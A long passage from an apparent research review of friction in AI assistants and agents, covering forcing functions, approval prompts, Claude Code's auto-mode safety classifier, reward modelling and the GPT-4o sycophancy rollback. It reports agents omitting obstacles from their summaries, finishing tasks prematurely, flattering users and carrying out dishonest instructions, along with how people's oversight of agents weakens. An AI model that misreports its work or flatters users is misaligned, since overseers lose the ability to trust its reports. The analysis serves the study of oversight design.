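The benefits went mostly to people with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy on the full decision rose from 2% to 11%, while the others' rose from 3% to 6%, a change that could be due to chance. But the two groups improved by similar amounts (21 and 17 points) in picking the ingredient to remove. Oddly, the people who enjoy effortful thinking were the ones who liked the forcing functions less than the ordinary designs.

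Later experiments suggest that what people are asked to think about matters more than how much they have to think. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a piece of writing before they saw the draft. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding mental load. Questions about what would happen if a step changed worked less well, though users found them more helpful. Asking both kinds was no improvement. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), warnings about a chatbot's manipulative replies changed what people did, but when a prompt to reflect followed the warnings, they had no detectable benefit over no warning.

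### Six ways to slow down a chatbot

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, sorted 73 designs from earlier research and found that most either elicit a contribution from the user, restrict access to the output, or reshape the output itself. They then built two chatbots of each kind.

| Design | Mechanism | What the user meets | Rise in ownership |
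|---|---|---|---|
| Think Multiplier | Eliciting a contribution | Requests need at least 20 words, and replies are about half as long as the request | 1.92 |
| User Echo | Eliciting a contribution | The user writes a tentative answer before the chatbot replies | 1.04 |
| Hold Reveal | Restricting access | The reply is visible only while the user holds down 1, 2, 9 and 0 | 1.00 |
| Timer Lockout | Restricting access | The user slides a control to see the reply for 15 seconds, and can't copy it | 1.21 |
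| Less is More | Reshaping output | Each reply is one sentence long | 1.38 |
| Elenchus | Reshaping output | The chatbot replies only with questions | 2.25 |

Each of the 24 participants wrote one paragraph of 50 to 80 words with each design, one with ordinary ChatGPT and one alone, on subjects such as nuclear power. They rated how strongly they felt that the text was theirs on a five-point scale. The average with ChatGPT was 2.00, and the last column shows how much higher it was with each design. All six designs increased this sense of ownership, along with workload and time. Participants took 3.15 minutes on average with ChatGPT and more than twice as long with Think Multiplier.

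Fewer designs improved memory. After an interview and 50 sums, participants tried to reproduce what they had written. They recalled 38% of the paragraphs they had written with ChatGPT, and reliably more with every design except User Echo. Elenchus produced the largest gain, 40 percentage points. When they had to pick their own sentence from four options, only Less is More and Elenchus reliably beat ChatGPT. They chose correctly nearly 100% of the time with those two designs, compared with 63% with ChatGPT.

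These gains look less impressive when compared with the results of writing without a chatbot. People who wrote alone felt the strongest sense of ownership (4.71), had the best recall (88%), and on average took less time than people using any of the six designs. Chen and Gero did not grade the paragraphs, so the chatbots may have improved them. But someone who wants to feel ownership of a short text and remember it might as well write it alone if it needs no research. Friction makes more sense for work that the person couldn't do as well without the assistant.

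### Effort on the task and effort on the interface

Hold Reveal and Elenchus both make a chatbot harder to use, but they require different kinds of effort. Elenchus requires the user to work out an answer to a question about her argument, while Hold Reveal requires her to hold down four keys. One participant found that holding the keys left no hand free to scroll. Another said that when text disappeared, they were occupied with "how to deal with this sudden loss of info" instead of their ideas.

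Of the three payoffs described earlier, effort on the interface changes only how much work it takes to ask. It can persuade people to do the task themselves, as it did for at least one participant with Timer Lockout. That helps if they were delegating too much, but if they needed the information, they spend more effort for the same result. Effort on the task can also raise the chance of a right answer or give the person some practice. It isn't always clear from a design which kind of effort people will make. During Buçinca's 30-second wait, for example, they may form a guess of their own, which they can then compare with the AI's.

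The same design can also help or hinder, depending on the person and the moment. One participant already knew what to argue and only needed supporting facts, so Elenchus's questions got in the way. Think Multiplier made one participant think harder, while another complained of "things for the sake of writing things." Several participants would have liked questions while forming ideas and direct help later.

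Users who contribute at the start may also do little of the work that follows. User Echo made people state their own view first, but then gave them fairly complete prose that they could adopt, which may be why they remembered it no better. If a learner writes one sentence and the assistant turns it into a letter, she has contributed an idea but practised very little writing.

### Stating the goal before the draft

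A much larger experiment than Chen and Gero's tested a gentler kind of friction. Kewenig and colleagues, all at Microsoft Research, had 297 workers each write two professional briefs with GPT-5.3, one about a four-day week for city employees and the other about hybrid working at a client company.

In the first task, about half the participants saw two extra panels after typing their request. The first panel asked what the brief should convey, who would read it and what the reader should do afterwards. The second offered ways to break the work down, with choices of analysis, structure and points to consider. The program generated these options from each person's request and used their selections to write the draft. Everyone did the second task without the panels.

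| | Had the panels in task 1 | Never had the panels |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes, task 1 | 27.84 | 16.35 |
| Minutes, task 2 | 10.78 | 10.62 |
| Workload, task 1 (scale of 1 to 10) | 4.71 | 3.96 |
| Workload, task 2 | 4.08 | 3.93 |
| Recalled topic of task 1 | 64.6% | 45.6% |
| Recalled topic of task 2 | 54.4% | 38.0% |

The panels improved the first brief by 0.089 points on a four-point scale, or 0.29 standard deviations. This effect is small. A first brief written with the panels would score higher than one written without them about 58% of the time. In the second task, after the panels were removed, the difference was 0.070 points, or 0.21 standard deviations. This improvement was also small, but it took no extra time.

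A language model, GPT-5.4, graded the briefs on seven criteria, such as the quality of the argument and the credibility of the evidence. Its first grades seemed to favor headings, which were more common in briefs written with the panels, so the researchers removed all formatting and had it grade them again. On 107 briefs, its grades correlated moderately with those of human raters (0.66). The human ratings showed an advantage for the panels of 0.44 points in the first task and 0.43 in the second. The model's grades for the same briefs showed an advantage of about 0.07 in both, which could be due to chance. The human raters saw the formatting, so some of their preference may have been for the layout. Still, this comparison provides no evidence that the model exaggerated the benefit.

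Kewenig and colleagues did not preregister the study, so they had not publicly committed to their measures and analyses beforehand. Removing the formatting was sensible, but it was one of many choices researchers make during a study. Both effects were close to the threshold of significance (p = .008 and p = .037), and other choices might have changed the second result.

The evidence on memory is weaker. Only 159 people returned three days later, and they were asked only what each essay had been about. The researchers even accepted the topic of the other essay as a correct answer. The differences were statistically significant, even when the researchers estimated the missing answers, but the odds of remembering the first topic could have been anywhere from slightly higher to 21 times higher with the panels.

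People seem to have learned from the panels how to write better requests. In the second task, the requests of those who had used the panels scored 14.43 out of 39 for clear goals and a sensible breakdown of the work, compared with 11.07 for the others. Their second brief was also better, which suggests that they retained some of the improvement, though the better first brief could simply reflect better instructions to the model. The AI's drafts contained no planted errors, so the study doesn't show whether the panels help people catch mistakes.

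People did not notice the benefit. They rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale with the panels, and felt less in control of it. A company that chose between the two versions by user ratings would remove the panels, and the same problem arises when companies use ratings to train models.

### Starting alone

A designer can also ask people to work without the assistant for a while. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 393 people. Participants read a set of documents of mixed reliability about a company's proposal for dealing with chemical contamination, and wrote an essay defending a decision. They had 10 or 30 minutes. A chatbot with access to the documents was available for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

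| Average essay score | AI in the first third | AI throughout | AI in the last third | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the AI from the start did reliably better than those who got it only at the end. With 30 minutes, the order reversed. The reversal is well supported, but none of the differences between individual groups at 30 minutes was statistically significant, so starting alone when there is time is a reasonable bet but not an established rule.

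Getting the AI late did not raise people's scores above those of people who never had it, but it did make their essays less one-sided, with about the same number of arguments. People who worked alone for 30 minutes tended to pile up points for their own side, and consulting the AI late seems to have reminded them of the other side. The learner might use an assistant this way, finishing her draft and then asking what she has left out.

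Starting alone may also help later work more than the task at hand. Kewenig and colleagues cite a study in which students who had to generate ideas before consulting a model gained nothing immediately but improved most on a later task without AI. This would fit the evidence on lost practice. A company that judges such a feature by its immediate effect on essay quality could therefore reject it too soon.

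In 2026, a first-year computing course at the University of Auckland began requiring students to write a complete essay alone before asking an AI to refine it (Shakil, Denny and colleagues, 2027, *Scaffolding GenAI Use in Ethical Essay Writing*). Students had to reject any change to their argument and submit both versions. AI use rose from about two thirds of students to 93%, because the course now expected it, while the share of AI users who brainstormed with it fell from 47% to 15%. Students who used AI got about the same grades as those who didn't (14.83 and 14.50 out of 16). The course didn't randomly assign students to write a draft first, and it changed its marking scheme that year, so the results can't show whether the rule improved the essays. Markers also couldn't be sure that AI hadn't written the first draft.

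### Questions or sentences

Asking people to do more of the writing isn't always kinder to them, even when the writing is personal. In *Supporting Without Taking Over*, Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026) asked 401 people to write about what they were grateful for, an exercise meant to improve well-being. For some, an AI suggested the next words after a one-second pause. For others, it waited for 20 seconds of inactivity, then asked a reflective question, such as how a friendship had influenced a hobby, and left the writing to them.

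People who got suggested words rated the system as more usable than those who got questions, and their positive feelings rose more, even though the point of the exercise was to reflect. When asked to divide ownership of the text between themselves and the AI, those who got questions credited themselves with more of it, but they did not rate it as feeling more like their own. Some overlooked the questions, which appeared in a side panel, so the difference may reflect placement as much as the kind of help. Bui and colleagues did not test skill or overreliance, or follow participants beyond the session. Still, anyone who adds friction to benefit users should check that it helps them.

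### Learning modes and break reminders

Learning modes are the most prominent form of friction in commercial assistants. OpenAI added Study Mode to ChatGPT in July 2025. According to *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025), Study Mode asks questions and gives hints instead of showing the full answer, and Google's Guided Learning explains ideas gradually and checks the user's understanding along the way. Anthropic offers a Learning Mode in Claude. Users choose these modes and can leave them at any time.

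*TeachLM* (2025) reports an early outside assessment in which, over dozens of conversations, the three modes often gave away answers, asked multiple-choice questions instead of open ones and handled confusion badly. The tests were informal and run by people building their own teaching model, and the models behind the three modes have changed a great deal since.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports a much larger trial, run by Google's own LearnLM team. The team randomly assigned 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 pupils, either to use Guided Learning in half their weekly lessons for eight weeks or to continue as usual. This is a serious test of whether the product is useful in a school, but it isn't independent. It also compares an assistant with no assistant, so it can't isolate the effect of the friction. To do that, some classes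 would have to use the same model in its ordinary mode, as in the Turkish trial of a plain and a guarded tutor.

Some chatbots also suggest a break after a long session. This could help someone who has lost track of time, but session length is a poor measure of overreliance. The learner may spend an hour revising her own letter, while the manager accepts a wrong price in ten seconds. Chen and Gero cite research on phones and social media in which reminders, time limits and similar obstacles reduced mindless scrolling but also annoyed people. Someone using an assistant more often has a task to finish, and will presumably close the reminder and carry on.

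### Getting used to it, getting round it and leaving

People tend to stop noticing warnings they see often. *Safety Nudges* (2026), which tested a browser extension that adds warnings to chatbot conversations, cites this pattern from computer security and calls for longer trials. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found a behavioural sign of habituation in AI code review, where approval rates drifted steadily rather than changing suddenly. However, the reviewers' language did not deteriorate as predicted. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions alert fatigue among doctors and work in which forcing functions made people more inclined to follow the machine. The friction experiments described here mostly lasted a single session, so their effects may be close to the best a design will achieve.

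A required action can become as automatic as the click it was meant to interrupt. If the manager has to tick "I have checked the dates" forty times a day, he will soon tick it without looking. He would find it harder to choose between two dates without reading them, at least if the program doesn't always put the right one first.

People also find ways around friction. To reach Think Multiplier's 20-word minimum, one participant added strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. In Kewenig's second task, 40% of participants copied much of the assignment into their requests, despite a bonus for the best briefs. This shows how little some people want to specify, though they weren't avoiding the panels, which were gone by then. A designer can block each trick, but users will probably then spend more effort on the interface.

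Users can avoid friction most easily by switching to another product. Buçinca and colleagues warned that people might not adopt systems with forcing functions, and Kewenig and colleagues argue that users will decline an optional tool that feels less helpful, although they did not measure this. Losing a user hurts the company but may not hurt the user. If she moves to an equally good assistant without friction, she is about as well off as if the first company had never added any. The risk of losing users therefore helps more to explain why companies avoid friction than to show that friction is bad for users. A school or employer that chooses the software for everyone has less reason to worry about losing users, but it can't stop people from using other assistants on their own phones.

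### Whose effort, and who decides

An adult who asks for a finished letter usually has a reason, and a company that withholds it to improve her mind is being paternalistic. This objection is strongest when the company knows least about what she wants, and weak when she chooses the friction herself. A learner who tells the assistant to ask for her own sentence first is doing much the same thing as someone who puts her alarm clock across the room to make herself get up.

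But a choice that she can reverse instantly may not help on an evening when she is tired. The program could let her decide how hard the choice is to reverse. For instance, a change could take effect the next morning, with an exception for urgent letters. An employer, by contrast, may fairly require a check before a contract goes out because a mistake there also harms other people.

Friction also burdens some people much more than others. Hold Reveal requires two working hands, and Timer Lockout's 15 seconds may be too short for someone with dyslexia or a screen reader. A 20-word minimum takes half a minute at 40 words a minute, but four minutes for someone who types five words a minute with a switch or an eye tracker. Such users often rely on an assistant because a short request is enough, so asking them to write a draft first could remove the help that lets them do the job at all.

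A designer can reduce this burden by accepting speech as well as typing, never hiding text on a timer, and letting anyone turn the friction off without explaining why. The off switch also makes the friction easier for everyone else to avoid. That seems acceptable, but it is another reason to prefer friction that people would want to keep.

### When friction pays

To catch errors, friction needs to fall on the answers most likely to be wrong. In the earlier example, the assistant's 25 doubtful messages contained 17 errors and its other 75 contained 3. Suppose the manager has to spend 3 minutes making his own decision before seeing each draft, and that this changes his accuracy as much as the forcing functions did in the meal experiment, raising it 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowering it 5 points when the AI is right.

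If he has to do this for all 100 messages, he spends 300 minutes and gets no more of them right, because the new mistakes cancel the ones he avoids. If he does it only for the 25 doubtful ones, he spends 75 minutes and gets about 2.8 more right. If each right result is worth 60 minutes, he gains about 170 minutes for the 75 he spends. Buçinca and colleagues similarly recommended using forcing functions only in the small fraction of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. This approach depends on the assistant being able to identify doubtful answers and the manager knowing enough to decide better.

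The assistant's accuracy matters much less when the goal is to build a skill. The assistant should ask for effort first when the learner wants the skill, has time, and hasn't yet done the part she needs to practise. On a quiet afternoon, for example, it could ask her to write her own opening sentence. If she has a letter to the tax office due in ten minutes, the evidence on time pressure favours starting with the assistant.

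Friction that teaches people something may need to last only a short time. Kewenig's panels added 11.5 minutes, once. If people kept writing better requests for the next 50 briefs, the added time would average 14 seconds per brief, but the experiment followed them for only one more brief. A company could test whether the improvement lasts by showing the panels to new users for a week, removing them, and comparing those users' briefs three months later with those of people who never had the panels.

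## Handing whole tasks to AI agents

A manager who asks for a draft can read it before it has any effect, but an AI agent can change things before he has seen any of its work. Suppose he asks an agent to tidy his team's shared folder for a client, which holds 400 files from the past six years. Twenty minutes later, most of the files are in new places, a few are gone, and the agent has sent him a short message saying that the job is finished.

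He had few chances to step in. His first instruction also mattered more than it would for a draft, because the agent applied any misunderstanding of "tidy" to all 400 files. He will probably judge the work by the agent's own message, since checking the files would take about as long as sorting them himself. Small error rates also add up over a long job. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only about a 67% chance of finishing 40 steps without a mistake, unless it notices and repairs some of its errors.

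At each stage of the job, the design can draw his attention to what matters or away from it.

| Stage | Invites him to look | Invites him to look away |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the goal | The agent asks whether tidying includes deleting duplicates | Work starts as soon as he types "tidy this up" |
| Reviewing the plan | A preview of the new folders, with deletions at the top | Thirty similar steps above a bright "Start" button |
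| Approving actions | One question about 14 deletions, with the file names | The same "Allow?" box for opening a file and for deleting one |
| Watching progress | A count of files moved and deleted, and a stop button | A spinning wheel, or a technical log scrolling past |
| Reading the summary | What the agent couldn't do comes first, then a list of changes | "All done!" |

Users often don't need to watch an agent work. If an agent that reorganizes a folder keeps a copy of the original for a month, the user can ignore most of the file moves and reverse the occasional one that annoys somebody.

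### Stating the goal

A vague instruction leaves the agent to decide things that the user might have decided differently, and it can let the user avoid deciding them. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people instruct machines in tasks where cheating paid, such as reporting die rolls for money. Some people wrote explicit rules for what the machine should report, others chose its training data, and others only set a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. People delegated more cheating when they chose the data or set a goal, which let them get the machine to cheat without explicitly telling it to, than when they had to write the rules.

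An agent may also be less of a check on dishonesty than a colleague would be. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports that, in research it led, machines were often more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions.

These games were designed to reward cheating. An expenses claim gives an agent more to lie about than a shared folder, which offers little. If the manager tells an agent to "get back as much as you can", it may claim for a dinner with friends without his ever asking it to. Before starting, the agent could turn his goal into rules, for instance by asking whether to leave out meals with no client present. He could still choose to include them, but he would have to say so explicitly. Köbis and colleagues compared ways of giving instructions but did not test a question like this, so we can only guess at its effect.

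The same question helps an honest user. An agent may mistake two contracts with the same name for duplicates when each carries a different signature and only someone in the office knows that both matter. Such questions take time, as did the panels that asked people about their goals before writing a brief, but an agent has more reason to ask before moving 400 files than before writing a paragraph.

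### Plans that look right

Many agents show a plan before they act. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people use these plans. Its 248 participants worked with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo on six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. Depending on their group, they could edit the plan, approve or correct each action as the agent carried it out, do both, or do neither. Three of the six plans had flaws.

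| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan (no involvement) | Right result (no involvement) | Right result (involved in both stages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | Flawed | 89% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% | 52% |
| Alarm | Sound | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| Flights | Sound | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% | 22% |

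Trust stayed between 79% and 94% while the agent's success ranged from 0% to 98%. In Lee and See's terms, trust had almost no resolution. He and colleagues attribute this to how plausible the plans looked, since all of them were orderly and covered most of what the task required.

The researchers counted trust in any flawed plan as a mistake, which seems too harsh for the credit card payment. They graded that plan as flawed, but the agent usually got the right result anyway, so most people who trusted it were right to. Trust in the currency trades was clearly misplaced. The plan put both trades into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so the second trade never happened. After the agent had finished, 52% of the people who had only watched still trusted the outcome.

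The plan for the trip to Japan was sound, but when carrying it out, the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. People could not have detected this problem by reading the plan. Those who could correct the agent's actions got the right trip 22% or 23% of the time, compared with 3% to 6% for those who could not.

Letting people edit the plans did some harm. Of the 121 participants who could, 104 changed at least one plan, and on average their edits worsened all three of the plans that were already sound. Perhaps people given editing tools feel they ought to use them. Involvement also added mental effort and lowered people's confidence. Across the six tasks, all four groups averaged between 47% and 56% correct results, with no reliable differences between them.

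Agents in 2026 are far better than GPT-3.5-turbo and would rarely make these mistakes. But their plans presumably look at least as convincing, so there is no obvious reason to think people have become better at finding the remaining flaws.

The participants had to predict from a list of steps what the agent would do, which is hard for anyone who doesn't know how it works. He et al. suggest showing the predicted action beside each step, or letting the agent do a trial run so that people can decide from its results whether to step in. The agent could, for example, show the manager the new folders before it moves any files. He may not know whether step 14 is sensible, but he can see that this year's invoices would end up under "Archive".

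### Why people click "Allow"

The obvious safeguard is for the agent to ask permission before every action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did this by default until August 2026. Users approve 97% of these requests (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

A high approval rate is weaker evidence of careless review than it seems. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests. Careful reading also might not be worth the time. At 20 seconds each, reading a thousand requests takes about five and a half hours, which makes sense only if the damage from the one bad command would take longer than that to repair. That is usually true of damage to a customer database but not to a folder with a backup.

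In one experiment, Anthropic had an outside firm hire 1,053 professional testers for what the testers thought was a coding study. Partway through, the experiment replaced the text of one request for approval with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so they may have been more careless than people are at work. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the start. But one would expect this drop if people learn from each harmless request that the next will be harmless too. Anthropic's engineers call this approval fatigue in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

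A permission request also stops the work until the user answers, and clicking "Allow" is the quickest way to resume it. The box looks the same whether the agent is requesting to read a file or erase one. This design makes approval easy and gives users almost no reason to read the request. 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point turned off permission requests, either entirely or for shell commands, which can do nearly anything on a computer.

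### Grouping requests by consequence

Suppose tidying the folder takes 400 moves, 14 deletions and one change that lets people outside the firm see a subfolder. An agent that asks about everything makes 415 requests. If any move can be undone, the agent could make the moves without asking, list the 14 deletions together with a box to untick beside each, and ask separately about giving outsiders access. The manager would then have two decisions to make, both worth his attention.

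Fewer requests alone would not be enough, because five out of six testers let the dangerous command through even early in a session. The wording also has to improve, so that the manager reads "People outside the firm will be able to open these 30 contracts" instead of the name of a permission setting. He also needs to be able to refuse a single item, because a list can hide one bad deletion among 13 good ones.

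Some evidence suggests that people engage more with questions they can answer. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes and 3% of its requests to act. But they may reject a plan because they have changed their minds or want something added, and some of He's participants studied a plan and still missed its flaw. Still, people usually know more about what they want done than about whether a given command is safe.

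Claude Code's auto mode now sorts actions by consequence, but it mostly makes the decision for the user. A separate AI check allows safe actions and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user about each action. The automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that were also given to the testers.

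Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since it sells the product and longer unattended runs mean more use of it, but the gap between 89% and 13.6% is too wide for that interest to matter much. The company's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have chosen it to suit the job. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

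Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. None of this tests whether people decide well when an agent asks them only about the few actions that matter. A company could find out by planting the same dangerous command among five grouped requests for some users and among 50 separate ones for others.

### From approving to interrupting

People change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports the main figures from usage data Anthropic published in February 2026. New users of Claude Code automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%.

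In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Someone who approves each action has little need to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run steps in when it goes wrong. This is plausible, and it means that automatic approval is not the same as inattention. But the figures can't show whether people interrupted at the right moments, or how often they failed to interrupt when they should have. People who distrust the agent may also give up long before their 750th session, which would raise the average among those who stay. Manual approval was the default when Anthropic collected the data, and the company acknowledges that part of the rise may reflect users taking time to change that setting.

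Following the same people over time keeps dropouts from skewing the comparison. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first tenth of each person's reviews and the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on the code fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over roughly the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

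The paper favours habituation as the explanation, but its argument fails because it assumes that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more while inspecting just as closely. A sensible reviewer inspects less as errors become rarer, and good code needs fewer comments. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of whether the agents' code improved, so the reviewers may have become careless or may have adjusted correctly to better code.

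In any case, watching is a poor safeguard for long jobs. Over three months, the longest stretches that Claude Code worked without stopping grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, and hardly anyone will watch a log for that long. If an agent stops when it is unsure, the user doesn't have to guess when to look. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to the summary of Anthropic's findings on CFA UK's site. This only helps with problems the agent recognises, so it would not have stopped over the two contracts if it was sure they were duplicates.

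### When the agent leaves something out

A manager who hands a whole task to an AI agent may learn about the work only from the agent's summary. He can then rely on the agent to the right degree only if it reports honestly and, above all, includes what went wrong.

*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra had. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. This is encouraging because instructions are much easier to change than a model, but people who use the same models through another company's product may not get them. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge,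 2026) reports that early testers also complained that the models finished tasks prematurely. OpenAI answered that some of the testers had missed last-minute improvements.

If an agent fails to report even a few problems, it can create a lot of work for its manager. Suppose an agent does 100 jobs and an obstacle spoils 10 of them. If it reports all 10, the manager checks those and accepts the rest, which takes him 100 minutes at 10 minutes a check. If it reports only 5, the other 95 summaries look equally clean, but 5 of them are wrong, an error rate of 5.3%. If a right result is worth 300 minutes to him, checking is worthwhile above an error rate of about 4%, so he should check all 95 as well, which brings the total to 1,000 minutes. He probably won't spend that long, and so will accept 5 spoiled jobs.

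An agent could therefore do better work and still be harder to rely on sensibly. If a new version got only 8 jobs wrong but reported none of them, the manager would have fewer failures but wouldn't know which jobs to check.

Few people will read a four-page report on a tidied folder, so listing every difficulty has a drawback too. If the agent failed to open a file but succeeded on a second try, it can leave that out. If it never opened the file and guessed from the name where to put it, the manager needs to know that before reading about the 399 files that went well.

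The program can also supply part of the record without relying on the agent's account. Ordinary software can compare the folder before and after the task, list every file that moved, changed or disappeared, and offer to restore each one. The list would reveal a deletion that the agent left out of its account. It would not show that the agent had guessed where to file the 2021 invoices, because they would look like any other moved files.

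## What assistants are trained and instructed to do about reliance

Developers influence how an assistant behaves by rewarding some answers over others during training and by writing down how it should behave. Training largely determines whether an agent admits that it guessed where to file an invoice, and whether an assistant answers a learner's question about one verb with a short correction or a whole new letter.

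### How choices become scores

Many developers train their assistants on human preferences. The assistant writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. The developer uses many of these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. The developer then adjusts the assistant, over many rounds, so its answers score higher.

The Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952, connects the scores with the choices:

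P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

Here *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. The formula predicts that people will choose each answer half the time if the scores are equal, and will choose A 73% of the time if its score is one point higher. Training the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

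Suppose people compare two replies to someone who wants help with a letter, one a finished letter and the other a note on what to fix. If 70% choose the letter, the formula puts it 0.85 points ahead. An assistant that only maximised its score would then write the letter every time, although 30% of people preferred the note.

Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the model's earlier behaviour. In the standard version, the best policy multiplies the earlier odds of one reply over another by exp(score difference ÷ penalty weight). If the assistant previously gave the two replies equally often and the penalty weight is 0.1, the best policy writes about 4,800 letters for every note. Real training may stop well short of that ratio, but it pushes in the same direction. A reward model can also learn to score the note higher for people who are practising, if their requests show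 it and raters prefer the note in those cases.

The raters usually judge an answer as soon as they have read it, when the letter is finished and the note lists work still to do. The note helps next month, when the learner writes a better letter alone, but nobody records a rating then. She might well choose the letter herself. In Kewenig and colleagues' experiment, workers rated the AI as less helpful when it included the panels that improved their later requests. Agreement has a similar advantage in ratings, since people in Naveed and Fain's study found the most accurate persona the least respectful.

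An immediate rating is much less of a problem for the manager, who wanted a letter, got one, and can see whether the tone is right. The rating is misleading when the value of the help comes later, or when the answer contains a mistake he can't see.

### The buttons under the answer

Companies also collect ratings from their users. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) applied Davis's verbs to ChatGPT's 2023 feedback buttons, drawing on a survey of 526 users. Users could rate an answer thumbs up or down with one click, which opened a window for comments with boxes to tick. If they regenerated an answer, they could mark the new one as better, worse or the same.

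In Davis's terms, the buttons encouraged simple, frequent ratings of how well an answer performed and discouraged discussion among users. Cooper and Zafiroglu are mainly concerned about power, because each user sends a verdict to the company but has no say in what the product is for. Their analysis also helps explain the bias toward quick approval, because a button under an answer prompts users to rate it when they receive it. The learner could return a month later to mark down a letter that taught her nothing, but she would have to find the old conversation and realise that the letter was why she hadn't learned.

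Feedback clicks are still useful. OpenAI used reports of false answers, along with other data, to make GPT-4 invent facts less often than GPT-3.5. This kind of feedback works best on faults that users can notice and report, such as a false date.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

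The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs up and down. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison of the model with and without each change. The thumbs-based reward may therefore have contributed less than people usually suggest.

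The failure in testing is better documented. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the new reward also used those ratings. A model trained to get more approval will tend to pass a test that measures approval. Only the expert testers used a different standard, and OpenAI overruled them.

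In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. The second promise is easier to keep, because a company can let a tester veto a launch right away but has to wait to measure long-term satisfaction.

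### Approval before and after regret

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar problems in the everyday use of Claude. They had a language model classify 1.5 million conversations by "disempowerment potential", meaning whether they could leave users with false beliefs, value judgements that were not really their own, or actions that didn't fit their values. In one pattern, people repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and appeared to send the AI's words almost unchanged. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind of severe case, involving false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

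To see how users felt about such conversations, they analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

When the conversation showed that users had actually gone against their own values by using the AI's wording or following its moral verdicts, the share of thumbs up was well below average, often because they regretted it. Some wrote "it wasn't me" about messages they had sent. When users had adopted false beliefs, the share stayed above average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

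This pattern fits the argument about timing, but the ratings come from different conversations. Nobody rated the same exchange before and after its consequences, and users chose whether to rate. The data also can't show how the same people would have rated a reply that left the decision to them. As Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, the high ratings might reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else, which isn't always a mistake.

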